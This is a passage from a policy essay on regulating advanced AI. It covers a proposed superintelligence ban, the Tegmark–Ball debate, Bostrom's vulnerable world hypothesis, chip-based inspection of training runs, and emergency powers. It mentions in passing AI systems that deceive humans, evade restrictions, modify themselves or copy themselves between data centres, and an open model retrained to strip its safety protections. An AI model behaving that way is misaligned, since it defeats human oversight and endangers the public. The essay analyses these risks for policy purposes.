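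The bill also bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". As Reason quotes it, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

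Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would immediately halt work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and obtain final approval before public release. Penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations and reach 20 years in prison in some cases, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The sponsors also announced a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk defines as the forced dissolution of a company.

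| Part of the bill | Rule or management | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | A rule with an uncertain edge | Everyone has the same duty, but a court would have to decide what counts as "most domains" |
| Ban on precursor traits | A rule in form only | "Could lead to" has no clear limit |
| Pause at 10²⁵ operations | A rule while it lasts | Anyone can count operations, but the executive controls when the pause ends |
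| Plans, approvals and charters | Management, unless approval is shall-issue | The department's rules do not exist yet |
| Prison and dissolution | Enforcement of a rule | A court has to find a breach first |

The ban on precursor traits is the weakest of the provisions that look like rules. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, and the Court found that they had no clear way to estimate its risk or to decide how much risk was enough. The precursor ban could cause similar trouble, because a court would have to decide what a trait might lead to in systems that nobody has built.

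Reason, a libertarian magazine unsympathetic to a new federal department, complains mainly that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the bill's list. A court might read "automate" more narrowly than the press release does, but few engineers would risk 20 years in prison on that. Because the ban covers possession and funding, it could also reach customers and investors. With so many people in breach, prosecutors could choose whom to charge, like the supervisors in Fuller's washroom example.

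The pause is the most clearly worded part of the bill, but its ending is badly designed. It has no end date, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department unfilled, or end it quickly by filling them and publishing a few pages of rules. Congress could fix this by setting a date on which the pause lapses unless both houses renew it.

How the charters would work depends on rules that the department has yet to write. It could publish tests and charter every company that passed them. But a department that reads each company's plans before work begins will form opinions about them, and nothing in the published accounts of the bill obliges it to grant a charter to anyone. The charters, which would last longer than the rest of the bill, are therefore also the part most likely to lead to the department managing the companies' work.

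Casar has since called, in November, for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds. *Reason* notes that the present bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

### Tegmark and Ball on whether to ban or to license

Most of the arguments over the bill had already been made in a debate about an earlier, vaguer proposal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Soon afterwards its co-founder, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, defended the idea against Ball in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

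Ball began with the problem of defining superintelligence. He imagined a model that had largely solved mathematics, wrote code and reasoned about law better than any person, and sped up AI research. He expected such a model by about 2030 and thought it would not necessarily be dangerous, but that any statutory definition of superintelligence would probably cover it. The Sanders and Casar bill supports his point, because the first trait it lists is the ability to speed up AI research. Ball also asked how anyone would learn to make such systems safe if nobody could build them. Presumably, he argued, the state would authorise one group to do the research, and the ban would create a monopoly, perhaps "a global governmental cartel".

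Tegmark surprised his opponent by agreeing that the law should not define superintelligence. He wanted it to list unacceptable outcomes, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and to require companies to show independent experts that their models would not cause them. He compared this with the FDA. Although he had come to defend a ban, his proposal was a form of licensing that depends heavily on judgment.

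Ball replied that regulators do not usually ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials require evidence that an aeroplane's turbine blades and other parts meet known standards, not proof that it will never crash, and a general-purpose model has no comparable list of parts. Tegmark answered that builders of nuclear reactors must show by calculation that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years. American regulators treat that number as a benchmark more than a legal limit, but his example shows what a shall-issue licence for a dangerous technology might look like. It also supports Ball, because engineers must know how often pumps and valves fail to calculate the risk of a meltdown.

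Ball also worried that a board with power over every powerful model would hear from each profession that feared for its jobs, and might block a good model because it displaced workers. He said that if the Supreme Court voted on each release, and only on whether the model was likely to take over the world, the results would not concern him much, though he would not support such a law. But he thought no real agency would stay so narrow. Sanders's remarks lend this some weight, since Roll Call reports that he spoke of dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system as well as of catastrophe. A statute can limit this risk by listing the only grounds on which the agency may refuse a model and leaving employment off the list, though the agency would still have discretion within those grounds.

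Tegmark's best example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He argued that no legislature could have listed that harm in advance, so the law should make companies look for harms. He was wrong to say that the drug had maimed more than 100,000 American babies. It injured over 10,000 worldwide and very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey would not approve it. The true history supports his argument better. Under the law of the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much like a shall-issue licence with a deadline. Kelsey kept returning the application as incomplete. She was worried about nerve damage in adults but had no proof of anything worse. A reviewer who followed the rules strictly might have let the drug through.

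This is the strongest evidence in the debate for official discretion, and defenders of general rules should acknowledge that. Ball answers, in effect, that the same discretion also does harm that nobody sees. The FDA expects companies to test a drug on a large group of people and show average results. He thinks this works badly for treatments made for one patient, and that the industry built around those trials resists change. He thought a similar regime for AI might be worse for both safety and innovation.

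They also disagreed widely about the odds. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if nothing like an FDA for AI existed. Ball put the chance that AI systems would seize control and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. But if such an event killed everyone, Ball's figure would still amount to 800,000 expected deaths, more than enough to justify some precautions. Ball conceded this in principle when he agreed that liability is a poor answer to losses larger than any company's balance sheet. He preferred precautions elsewhere, for instance at firms that synthesise DNA to order, which can screen their customers' orders. Such screening is a familiar kind of general rule, but it does not address the risk of a developer losing control of a model.

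Ball and Tegmark came closer to a question that a statute could settle when they discussed recursive self-improvement. Ball observed that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that no such loop has run out of control. Tegmark replied that there had always been "humans in the loop". If he is right that human involvement is what matters, a legislature could require it without defining superintelligence: "No one may begin a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations that an AI system has designed unless a named person has reviewed and approved the design." Anyone can obey this rule, and no official has to approve a project. But it would do little good if the named person approved designs without checking them, and the only evidence of a breach would usually be on the company's own servers.

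## Detecting breaches without watching everyone

Suppose a rule forbids developers to let an AI system design its next training run without human review. A developer could break the rule on its own servers and hide the breach there. The state would have to inspect those servers to find it, and a great many others if many people owned similar machines. A rule can therefore have the right form and still need more policing than a free country would tolerate. Whether AI can be governed by rules at all may depend on how they can be enforced.

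American police make an arrest in little more than half of murder cases and in about one burglary in seven. Ordinary criminal law still works tolerably well, because the fear of arrest deters most people and society can carry on after an unsolved crime.

A law against an act that could end civilisation has to stop almost every attempt. Suppose ten groups a year attempt such an act and the police stop 99 in every 100 attempts. Over a century there would be 1,000 attempts, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 1 in 23,000. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police could miss only one attempt in 100,000.

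### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason. If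 it had confiscated glass, it would have missed some pieces because glass was everywhere.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have the usual range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means an event that kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

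| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make | A few people with unusual motives | Near-perfect policing of individuals |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states with a strong incentive to strike | Agreements that someone can enforce on states |
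| Type 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight damage | Ordinary regulation, adopted in every country |
| Type 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who misjudged the risk | More caution before the first use |

Advanced AI could create several of these. A model that enabled any customer to make a pandemic virus would resemble the easy bomb. Bostrom likens a race to build superintelligence to the first strike, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A laboratory that lost control of a model it believed to be safe would resemble the physics experiment. Of these AI dangers, only the virus gives the state a reason to watch ordinary people. The other two arise among developers, and so far few organisations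 can build such models.

For the easy bomb, Bostrom considers gentler remedies and finds them too weak. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Governments could slow dangerous research and speed up protective research, but this might only delay the danger. They could try to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, but some weapons would need only one willing user. He guesses that halving that number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Restricting materials works if they are rare, but not if they are already widely available. The remaining option is to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an attack.

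He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for a better view or dispatch a drone. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments would have to build it before the dangerous discovery, because the first attack might follow within hours or days of publication.

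Bostrom admits that even an unused system of this kind would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it to work only when several independent parties give permission. He presents the argument as one reason in favour of such powers and declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against them, though critics often read the paper as a recommendation.

A law that made everyone wear a tag would meet several of the tests for a general rule, since the legislature could publish it in advance, it would name nobody, and anyone could comply. Its main fault is that people would have to give the state a continuous record of their lives merely for being alive, whereas drivers have to buy insurance only because they chose to drive. People would be working for the state's project much as conscripts do, and officers could question them before they had broken any other law.

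### Whether surveillance would help

Liberal critics of the paper reply that universal surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. It may be unnecessary because other inventions could protect people instead, as cheap vaccines and better masks might against an engineered virus. Bostrom's defenders answer that if masks and vaccines were enough, the virus would not be a black ball. That is correct by definition, but it gives little guidance to legislators, who cannot know in advance whether a defence will be found.

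Some of these critics want faster technological progress because it would shorten the wait between a danger and its antidote. But an antidote also has to be distributed after it is invented. An attacker has to release a virus only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

The claim that surveillance is insufficient is harder to answer. A government with the power to prevent a disaster may not use that power. Many governments could tax pollution but subsidise fossil fuels instead, because the people who gain from the subsidies are better organised than the people who lose. A world government would face the same pressure and would have no rivals to learn from. It would also want powerful weapons to put down revolts and powerful AI to interpret eight billion video feeds, so it would develop some of the technologies it was supposed to control.

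States have also carried out many of the worst massacres in history, often against their own subjects. No state has yet killed 15 per cent of humanity, which would now be about 1.2 billion people, so this record does not prove that surveillance would be worse than the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. But any estimate of the lives surveillance might save must also include the people a surveillance state might kill.

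The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger more seriously than these critics do, and is nearly as wary of the remedy. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a cheap, simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether a procedure is ruinous depends partly on circumstances, since a virus that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune. But Nielsen thinks some recipes might defeat every defence, so the only protection would be not to discover them. He expects that science will one day find recipes for ruin and that superintelligent AI would hasten this. He admits that this is an intuition shaped by his training, and that people from other fields often do not share it.

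In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty and privacy as people have now. He finds the poor record of existing systems somewhat encouraging, because governments or companies built most of them for their own benefit, with little outside oversight, so designers have hardly begun to look for better ones.

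Fire safety is a modest example. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, notes that Americans spend more than $300 billion a year on it. They use fire-resistant materials, building codes and early detection systems rather than trying to make matches safe. A smoke alarm monitors a bedroom all night but records nothing about the people in it. Nielsen wants surveillance to have similar built-in limits, because otherwise the watchers gain power over the people they watch. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this in general.

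### How many people could commit the act

The argument for watching everyone depends on how many people could break the rule. In a 1974 book, Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, hinted that a crude bomb could be very simple to make. Nielsen recounts that at least two people then worked out plausible designs of their own. Neither could have built a bomb without fissile material, which a few governments control fairly well. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on reactors and enrichment plants instead of watching physics students.

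If a catastrophic use of AI needs an input as scarce as plutonium, a state can enforce a ban by inspecting the few places that have it. American law already has a suitable procedure. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. To get one, they must show that they chose the site under a general and neutral plan, but they do not have to suspect the owner of anything.

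An AI statute could set a size above which facilities are open to inspection and require a judge to approve the method of choosing among them. It could also limit what inspectors may examine and stop prosecutors from using anything else the inspectors find. The owner of a large data centre would then be much like a restaurant owner, who accepts hygiene inspections as a condition of serving food. The duty would remain a general rule, and most citizens would never be inspected.

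If anyone with a laptop could do the same damage, no inspection plan would work. The state would have to watch everyone or rely on defences such as screening synthetic DNA orders, repairing vulnerable software and stockpiling masks. If several thousand organisations had the necessary equipment, the state could still inspect them under warrants, but it would need a much larger inspectorate, and most of the organisations it visited would have nothing to do with frontier AI.

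### How scarce computing is, and for how long

The computing needed to train frontier models is much more like plutonium than like glass, because it depends on a few suppliers and large sites. The American company Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it identified, and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of this computing power, up from 40 per cent in 2019. These shares are rough, because the paper estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The largest cluster in the data, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and needed about 300 megawatts of power, a demand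 that an owner could hardly hide from the electricity company.

The scarcity of chips helps only while the dangerous act needs a great deal of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which means it falls by almost two thirds each year. If a dangerous training run needed 100,000 chips today and the requirement fell to exactly a third each year, the same run would need about 410 chips in five years.

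| Years from now | Chips needed | Cost at $30,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $3 billion |
| 1 | 33,000 | $1 billion |
| 3 | 3,700 | $110 million |
| 5 | 410 | $12 million |
| 8 | 15 | $450,000 |

After five years, the run would need about 410 chips. They would use around 0.6 megawatts, less than many factories. Inspectors who had started with a few giant companies would now have to visit universities, banks and film studios. The number of chips might fall faster, because each generation is more powerful than the last.

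The number of chips needed might also fall more slowly. Epoch AI measured general performance at predicting text, and the computing power needed for dangerous abilities may not fall at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the improvement appears only when developers train at large scale, so small developers may gain less. If the requirement only halved each year, the run would still need about 3,100 chips after five years. The rate affects how many inspectors are needed, but the number of places to inspect keeps growing either way.

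A finished model can spread much faster than the ability to train one, because copying it takes almost no computation. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can download them. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. It also found in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as capable as the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

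Safety training gives little protection once a model's weights are public. Nielsen describes an experiment in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an open model for only a few hundred dollars, after which it gave far more help with making pandemic agents.

Inspecting data centres might therefore delay a dangerous model for several years, but the delay would end as soon as someone published or stole the weights. A state that relies on inspection also needs a rule against releasing the weights of any model that fails a published test for such dangers, and a rule requiring developers to guard those weights. It can enforce both rules on the few companies that hold the weights. But other developers will eventually be able to train similar models cheaply, so the state would have to use the delay to improve its defences.

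### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but cannot see what they are computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out without reading the owner's data. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint would identify the weights without revealing them. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check whether the declared runs could have produced them. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of an undeclared run.

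Suppose a developer hides a run on 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. An inspector who checks 300 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If the hidden run needs only 410 chips, the chance falls to 71 per cent. But training a large model usually takes weeks or months, so an inspector can return, whereas police looking for someone with a home-made bomb seldom get a second or third opportunity. Three such inspections during the 410-chip run would raise the chance of catching it to more than 97 per cent.

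These figures assume that the chips record accurately and that the inspectors know where all the chips are. An owner has physical control of the chips and may try to tamper with them. A register of sales would help inspectors find the chips, but smugglers can evade it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for the run in the example. Shavit's method would catch hidden training in known data centres, but a state would need other evidence, such as electricity use and reports from employees, to find unknown ones.

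Similar techniques could limit what inspectors learn in other fields. Nielsen mentions a form of encryption that would let a DNA supplier's orders be screened for dangerous sequences without exposing the rest of their contents. He also mentions nuclear inspections based on zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company that fears for its trade secrets has less reason to resist such an inspection, and an official has less opportunity to use it to influence the company's research.

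### When enforcement works too well

AI could also make enforcement too effective. Kolt observes that regulators and police have never been able to detect most breaches of the law. AI agents might achieve "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities discover and punish even the most trivial offence. This would make civil disobedience almost impossible, and people who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before a court could hear their case.

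If police could stop every breach in advance, some legal challenges would be lost. Had the Birmingham police been able to detect every plan to march without a permit and stop the marchers before they left home, Fred Shuttlesworth might never have had a conviction for the Supreme Court to overturn. American courts hear some challenges from people who have not yet broken a law, but many important cases began with someone who had.

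Kolt also warns that such enforcement would give power to whoever controls the AI agents. A government could use them to suppress dissent, and a company that supplied them could direct them to overlook breaches that suited its business. Full detection would not ensure equal treatment, because officials with a record of everyone's minor offences could still choose whom to prosecute, as in Fuller's washroom example.

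A state can want near-perfect enforcement of one or two prohibitions without wanting it for every law. Even Bostrom argues only for the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But equipment installed for one purpose often serves others. If every home had a camera to detect bomb-making, the police could use the same footage to find illegal gamblers or the organisers of a strike. A statute could forbid this, but a later legislature could repeal it and keep the cameras.

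Chip inspections are less likely to become general surveillance, because a fingerprint of a model's weights contains no record of anyone's conversations or movements. Their limits are also partly physical, since officials would have to install different equipment to collect such records. That is a good reason to prefer them to broader monitoring of researchers and customers, even if broader monitoring would catch a few more breaches. This advantage lasts only as long as dangerous training requires so many chips that the state can find them.

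## Emergency powers and how to keep them temporary

Training takes so long that inspectors who miss a hidden run can come back the following week. But if a finished model began copying itself between data centres, officials might have only hours to respond and might need to give orders that no statute allowed. Most states keep emergency powers for such occasions. These let officials tell particular people what to do, which is the clearest form of managerial direction. A state could give such orders for a week and still be mainly a nomocracy, but probably not for twenty years.

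### Schmitt and the power to decide

The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) thought emergencies showed that no state is really governed by rules. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", he wrote at the start of *Political Theology* (1922). The exception was his term for a danger so extreme that no lawmaker could have described it beforehand. He argued that a constitution can at most specify who may act. That person must judge whether the danger exists and what will end it, and no rule can guide the judgment. Schmitt concluded that whoever makes this judgment is sovereign, and that liberals who believe in government by law depend on a power whose existence they deny.

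Events in Germany soon supported his argument. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president suspend several basic rights to restore order, but he had to withdraw his measures if parliament demanded it. In July 1930 parliament voted down a set of emergency economic decrees, so President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued them again. In February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, he signed another decree, which suspended freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary arrest and stayed in force until 1945. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in May 1933.

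A law can leave emergency measures open and still settle who declares an emergency, how long it lasts, who can end it and what remains forbidden. Schmitt was right that no list of dangers is ever complete, but it does not follow that the law cannot limit emergency powers. For example, no law lists the doors that a fire brigade may break down, but firefighters have to leave when the fire is out, and a court can decide afterwards whether they had a reason to enter. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution failed partly because it was badly drafted, since the president who used the powers could dissolve the parliament that was supposed to withdraw them.

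Schmitt could answer that rules about who decides are effective only if people obey them, and that frightened people may obey whoever seems able to save them. Careful drafting cannot prevent this, which is a reason to settle the rules in calm times and to avoid giving anyone an incentive to prolong the fear.

### Whether the powers outlast the danger

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in *State of Exception* (2003) that Schmitt's exception had become normal, and that democracies routinely governed by decree and special powers. In February 2020 he applied the theory to Covid-19, and described Italy's first restrictions as a frantic response to something not very different from influenza. He was wrong about the danger, as the disease killed more than 130,000 Italians in under two years. He was also largely wrong about how long the powers would last, since Italy ended its state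 of emergency in March 2022.

The American economist Robert Higgs made a more testable claim in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), that government works like a ratchet. It takes on new powers in a crisis and gives up only some of them afterwards, so it always ends up with more power than it would have had without the crisis. Officials and the people who benefit from a new programme defend it, voters get used to it, and government already has more power when the next crisis begins.

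Spending figures only weakly support this. The United States government spent roughly 10 per cent of national output in 1940, over 40 per cent in 1944 and between 11 and 12 per cent in 1948, so it reversed nearly all the wartime increase. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world, so war cannot be the only cause of government growth. But Higgs cared more about the range of a government's authority than about its budget, and he has better examples of that growing. Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the war, and they still do. Britain closed its pubs in the afternoon during the First World War, partly to keep munitions workers sober, and England kept the rule until 1988.

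Governments seem to give up emergency powers that inconvenience everybody, such as rationing and lockdowns, but tend to keep those that affect few people or have organised supporters. This is a problem for AI law, because an emergency power to direct the research of five companies would hardly trouble most voters, and some of the companies might come to support it if it kept new competitors out.

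### The National Emergencies Act and Sanders's speech

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". His statement changed no law, because under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

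The president can do so very easily, because the Act does not define an emergency and requires him only to issue a declaration and name the powers he means to use. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 statutory provisions that a declaration can activate. Some let the president take over or shut down communications facilities, control domestic transport, or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. Congress wrote these provisions with other dangers in mind, but a president who wanted to disconnect a data centre or cut off a developer's money would probably start with them.

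Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from lasting indefinitely. In 1973 a Senate committee had found four still in force, along with about 470 statutory provisions that gave the executive special powers. The oldest emergency dated from March 1933, when President Roosevelt closed the banks for a few days. The Act ended the old emergencies in 1978. It also made each new one lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, and allowed Congress to end one by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature.

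In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule a president in this way. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house. A president with 34 loyal senators can therefore keep an emergency going against the wishes of everyone else in Congress. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but his veto stood. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but according to Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, Congress has ignored this duty.

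About fifty national emergencies were in force in late 2026, and 24 of them were more than ten years old. The oldest, from November 1979, froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records that the president renewed it again in November 2025. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the 25th consecutive year according to Zhang's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026). One day in November the Congressional Record carried four renewals. The House met that day for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026).

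These numbers exaggerate how far Americans live under emergency rule. Most of the fifty emergencies impose sanctions on foreigners, and Goitein notes that Congress has largely accepted this as a routine tool of foreign policy. She finds only five declarations of other kinds before 2019, all of them after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Congress can also end an emergency when it agrees with the president. It did so for the first time under the Act in April 2023, when it ended the Covid emergency.

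Restraint has weakened since then. Goitein counts nine new declarations in the first eight months of Trump's second term, and argues that most were meant to get around Congress. President Biden had already tried to cancel student debt under an emergency power in 2022, but the Supreme Court stopped him. In his City Journal essay *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, the former federal judge Michael McConnell recalls a 1952 warning from Justice Robert Jackson, who suspected that the country's founders had left emergency powers out of the Constitution because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

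Sanders wanted Congress to pass an ordinary statute, not the president to use emergency powers. His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has been in a Senate committee since September, and he plans to bring it back in January. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him comparing AI to an unsafe toy and a restaurant that poisons its customers. Inspectors deal with both under general rules, without an emergency declaration. But Sanders's reasons also included lost jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, and a president who declared an emergency on those grounds could never honestly say that it was over.

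### Who declares an emergency, and who can end it

The oldest remedy is to keep the person who gains emergency powers from deciding when to invoke them. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the chief magistrates, appoint a dictator. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, explains that a consul could not appoint himself, so he had a strong reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months and could not renew his term. He depended on the Senate for money and had no authority to start an offensive war. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none stayed in office past his term.

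The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter drew on this history in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He thought democracies needed concentrated power in a crisis and should prepare for it openly. His conditions included that the powers end at a set time and that whoever held them not decide when they began or ended. Rome's later history shows the weakness of such limits. Sulla and Caesar both had armies. Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, with no time limit, after it had lain unused for 120 years, and Caesar accepted it for life in 44 BC. Ackerman adds that a modern country would be foolish to replace an experienced leader just as a crisis began.

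In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), Hayek called emergencies "the pretext on which the safeguards of individual liberty have been eroded". Yet he accepted that when the survival of the whole order is in danger, a free society may have to suspend its basic principle that the state coerces people only to enforce general rules. He also accepted Schmitt's claim that whoever can declare an emergency is sovereign, but only where the same body can also take the emergency powers. Under his plan, an elected assembly would declare the emergency, grant powers to the government and give up some of its own. It could take back the powers it had granted at any time. A standing committee would act until the full assembly could meet.

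The National Emergencies Act fails Hayek's test because the president declares the emergency, gains the powers and renews them. Other countries can pass the test formally but not in practice. In most parliamentary countries one party controls both the government and the legislature, so a legislature that declares an emergency gives the powers to its own leaders. No country has the kind of assembly Hayek wanted, whose members would serve single fifteen-year terms and be independent of political parties.

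Ackerman's plan relies on party politics. The executive may act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting. After that, the emergency lapses unless the legislature renews it by votes that become steadily harder to win.

| Stage | Length | Votes needed to continue | Senators who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | 1 week, or 2 if the legislature is not sitting | None | None |
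| First renewal | 2 or 3 months | A majority | 50 |
| Second renewal | 2 months | 60 per cent | 41 |
| Third renewal | 2 months | 70 per cent | 31 |
| Every later renewal | 2 months | 80 per cent | 21 |

Under Ackerman's proposal, 21 of the 100 American senators could end an emergency after about seven months, whereas under the present Act 34 can preserve one. Ackerman expects this to restrain the president from the start, because the president will soon need opponents' votes. It also helps cautious legislators, who can support the emergency while people are frightened and then vote against a later renewal without looking weak.

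Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, complains that presidents treat these powers as blank cheques. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), he and the legal scholar Joshua Braver propose short expiry dates, approval by Congress and closer review by judges. In an interview carried by KTTZ (2025), Goitein said that a bill the Republican senator Mike Lee introduced after the border-wall dispute would end each emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. This would correct the most important fault in the present law, which is that Congress must act to end an emergency rather than to extend it. But if Congress could approve by a simple majority, a president whose party controlled both houses would seldom have much trouble getting approval.

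### Breaking the law openly, or staying inside it

Other scholars doubt that emergency laws can stay temporary, because each use sets a precedent. The law professor Oren Gross proposed in 2003 that officials who face a catastrophe should break the law if they must, say publicly that they have done so, and let the public decide whether to forgive them. President Lincoln did something like this in 1861, when he raised troops and spent money without authority. He told Congress that he had acted "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to approve, which it did that August. Gross's method leaves the ordinary law unchanged, and the risk of prison should deter officials from breaking it without good cause.

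Ackerman objects that officials who have learned to take pride in breaking the law may then stir up the fear that excuses them. Ratification also protects only people whom the public likes. In 1942 the army removed more than 100,000 Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and Congress promptly made it a crime to disobey the removal orders. Congress offered compensation for lost property in 1948, but none for the detention itself until 1988. An official who illegally seized an unpopular AI company's servers would probably be forgiven too.

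In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), which draws on Fuller, the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues that emergency powers must always remain subject to law. He accepts such a power only if officials have to justify each use of it with reasons that a court or tribunal can examine. He uses the term "grey holes" for cases where some legal review exists but is too weak to restrain anyone. He considers these worse than open lawlessness because they make lawlessness look legal.

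In 2004, British judges gave an example of what he wants. After the attacks of 11 September, Parliament had allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Eight of the nine judges who heard the case in the House of Lords were willing to accept that an emergency existed. But a large majority held that the detention was unlawful under human rights law, because the government considered some British citizens just as dangerous and left them free. Parliament replaced the power a few months later. But the detainees had waited three years for the ruling, and a review that slow could not have helped anyone who needed an answer overnight.

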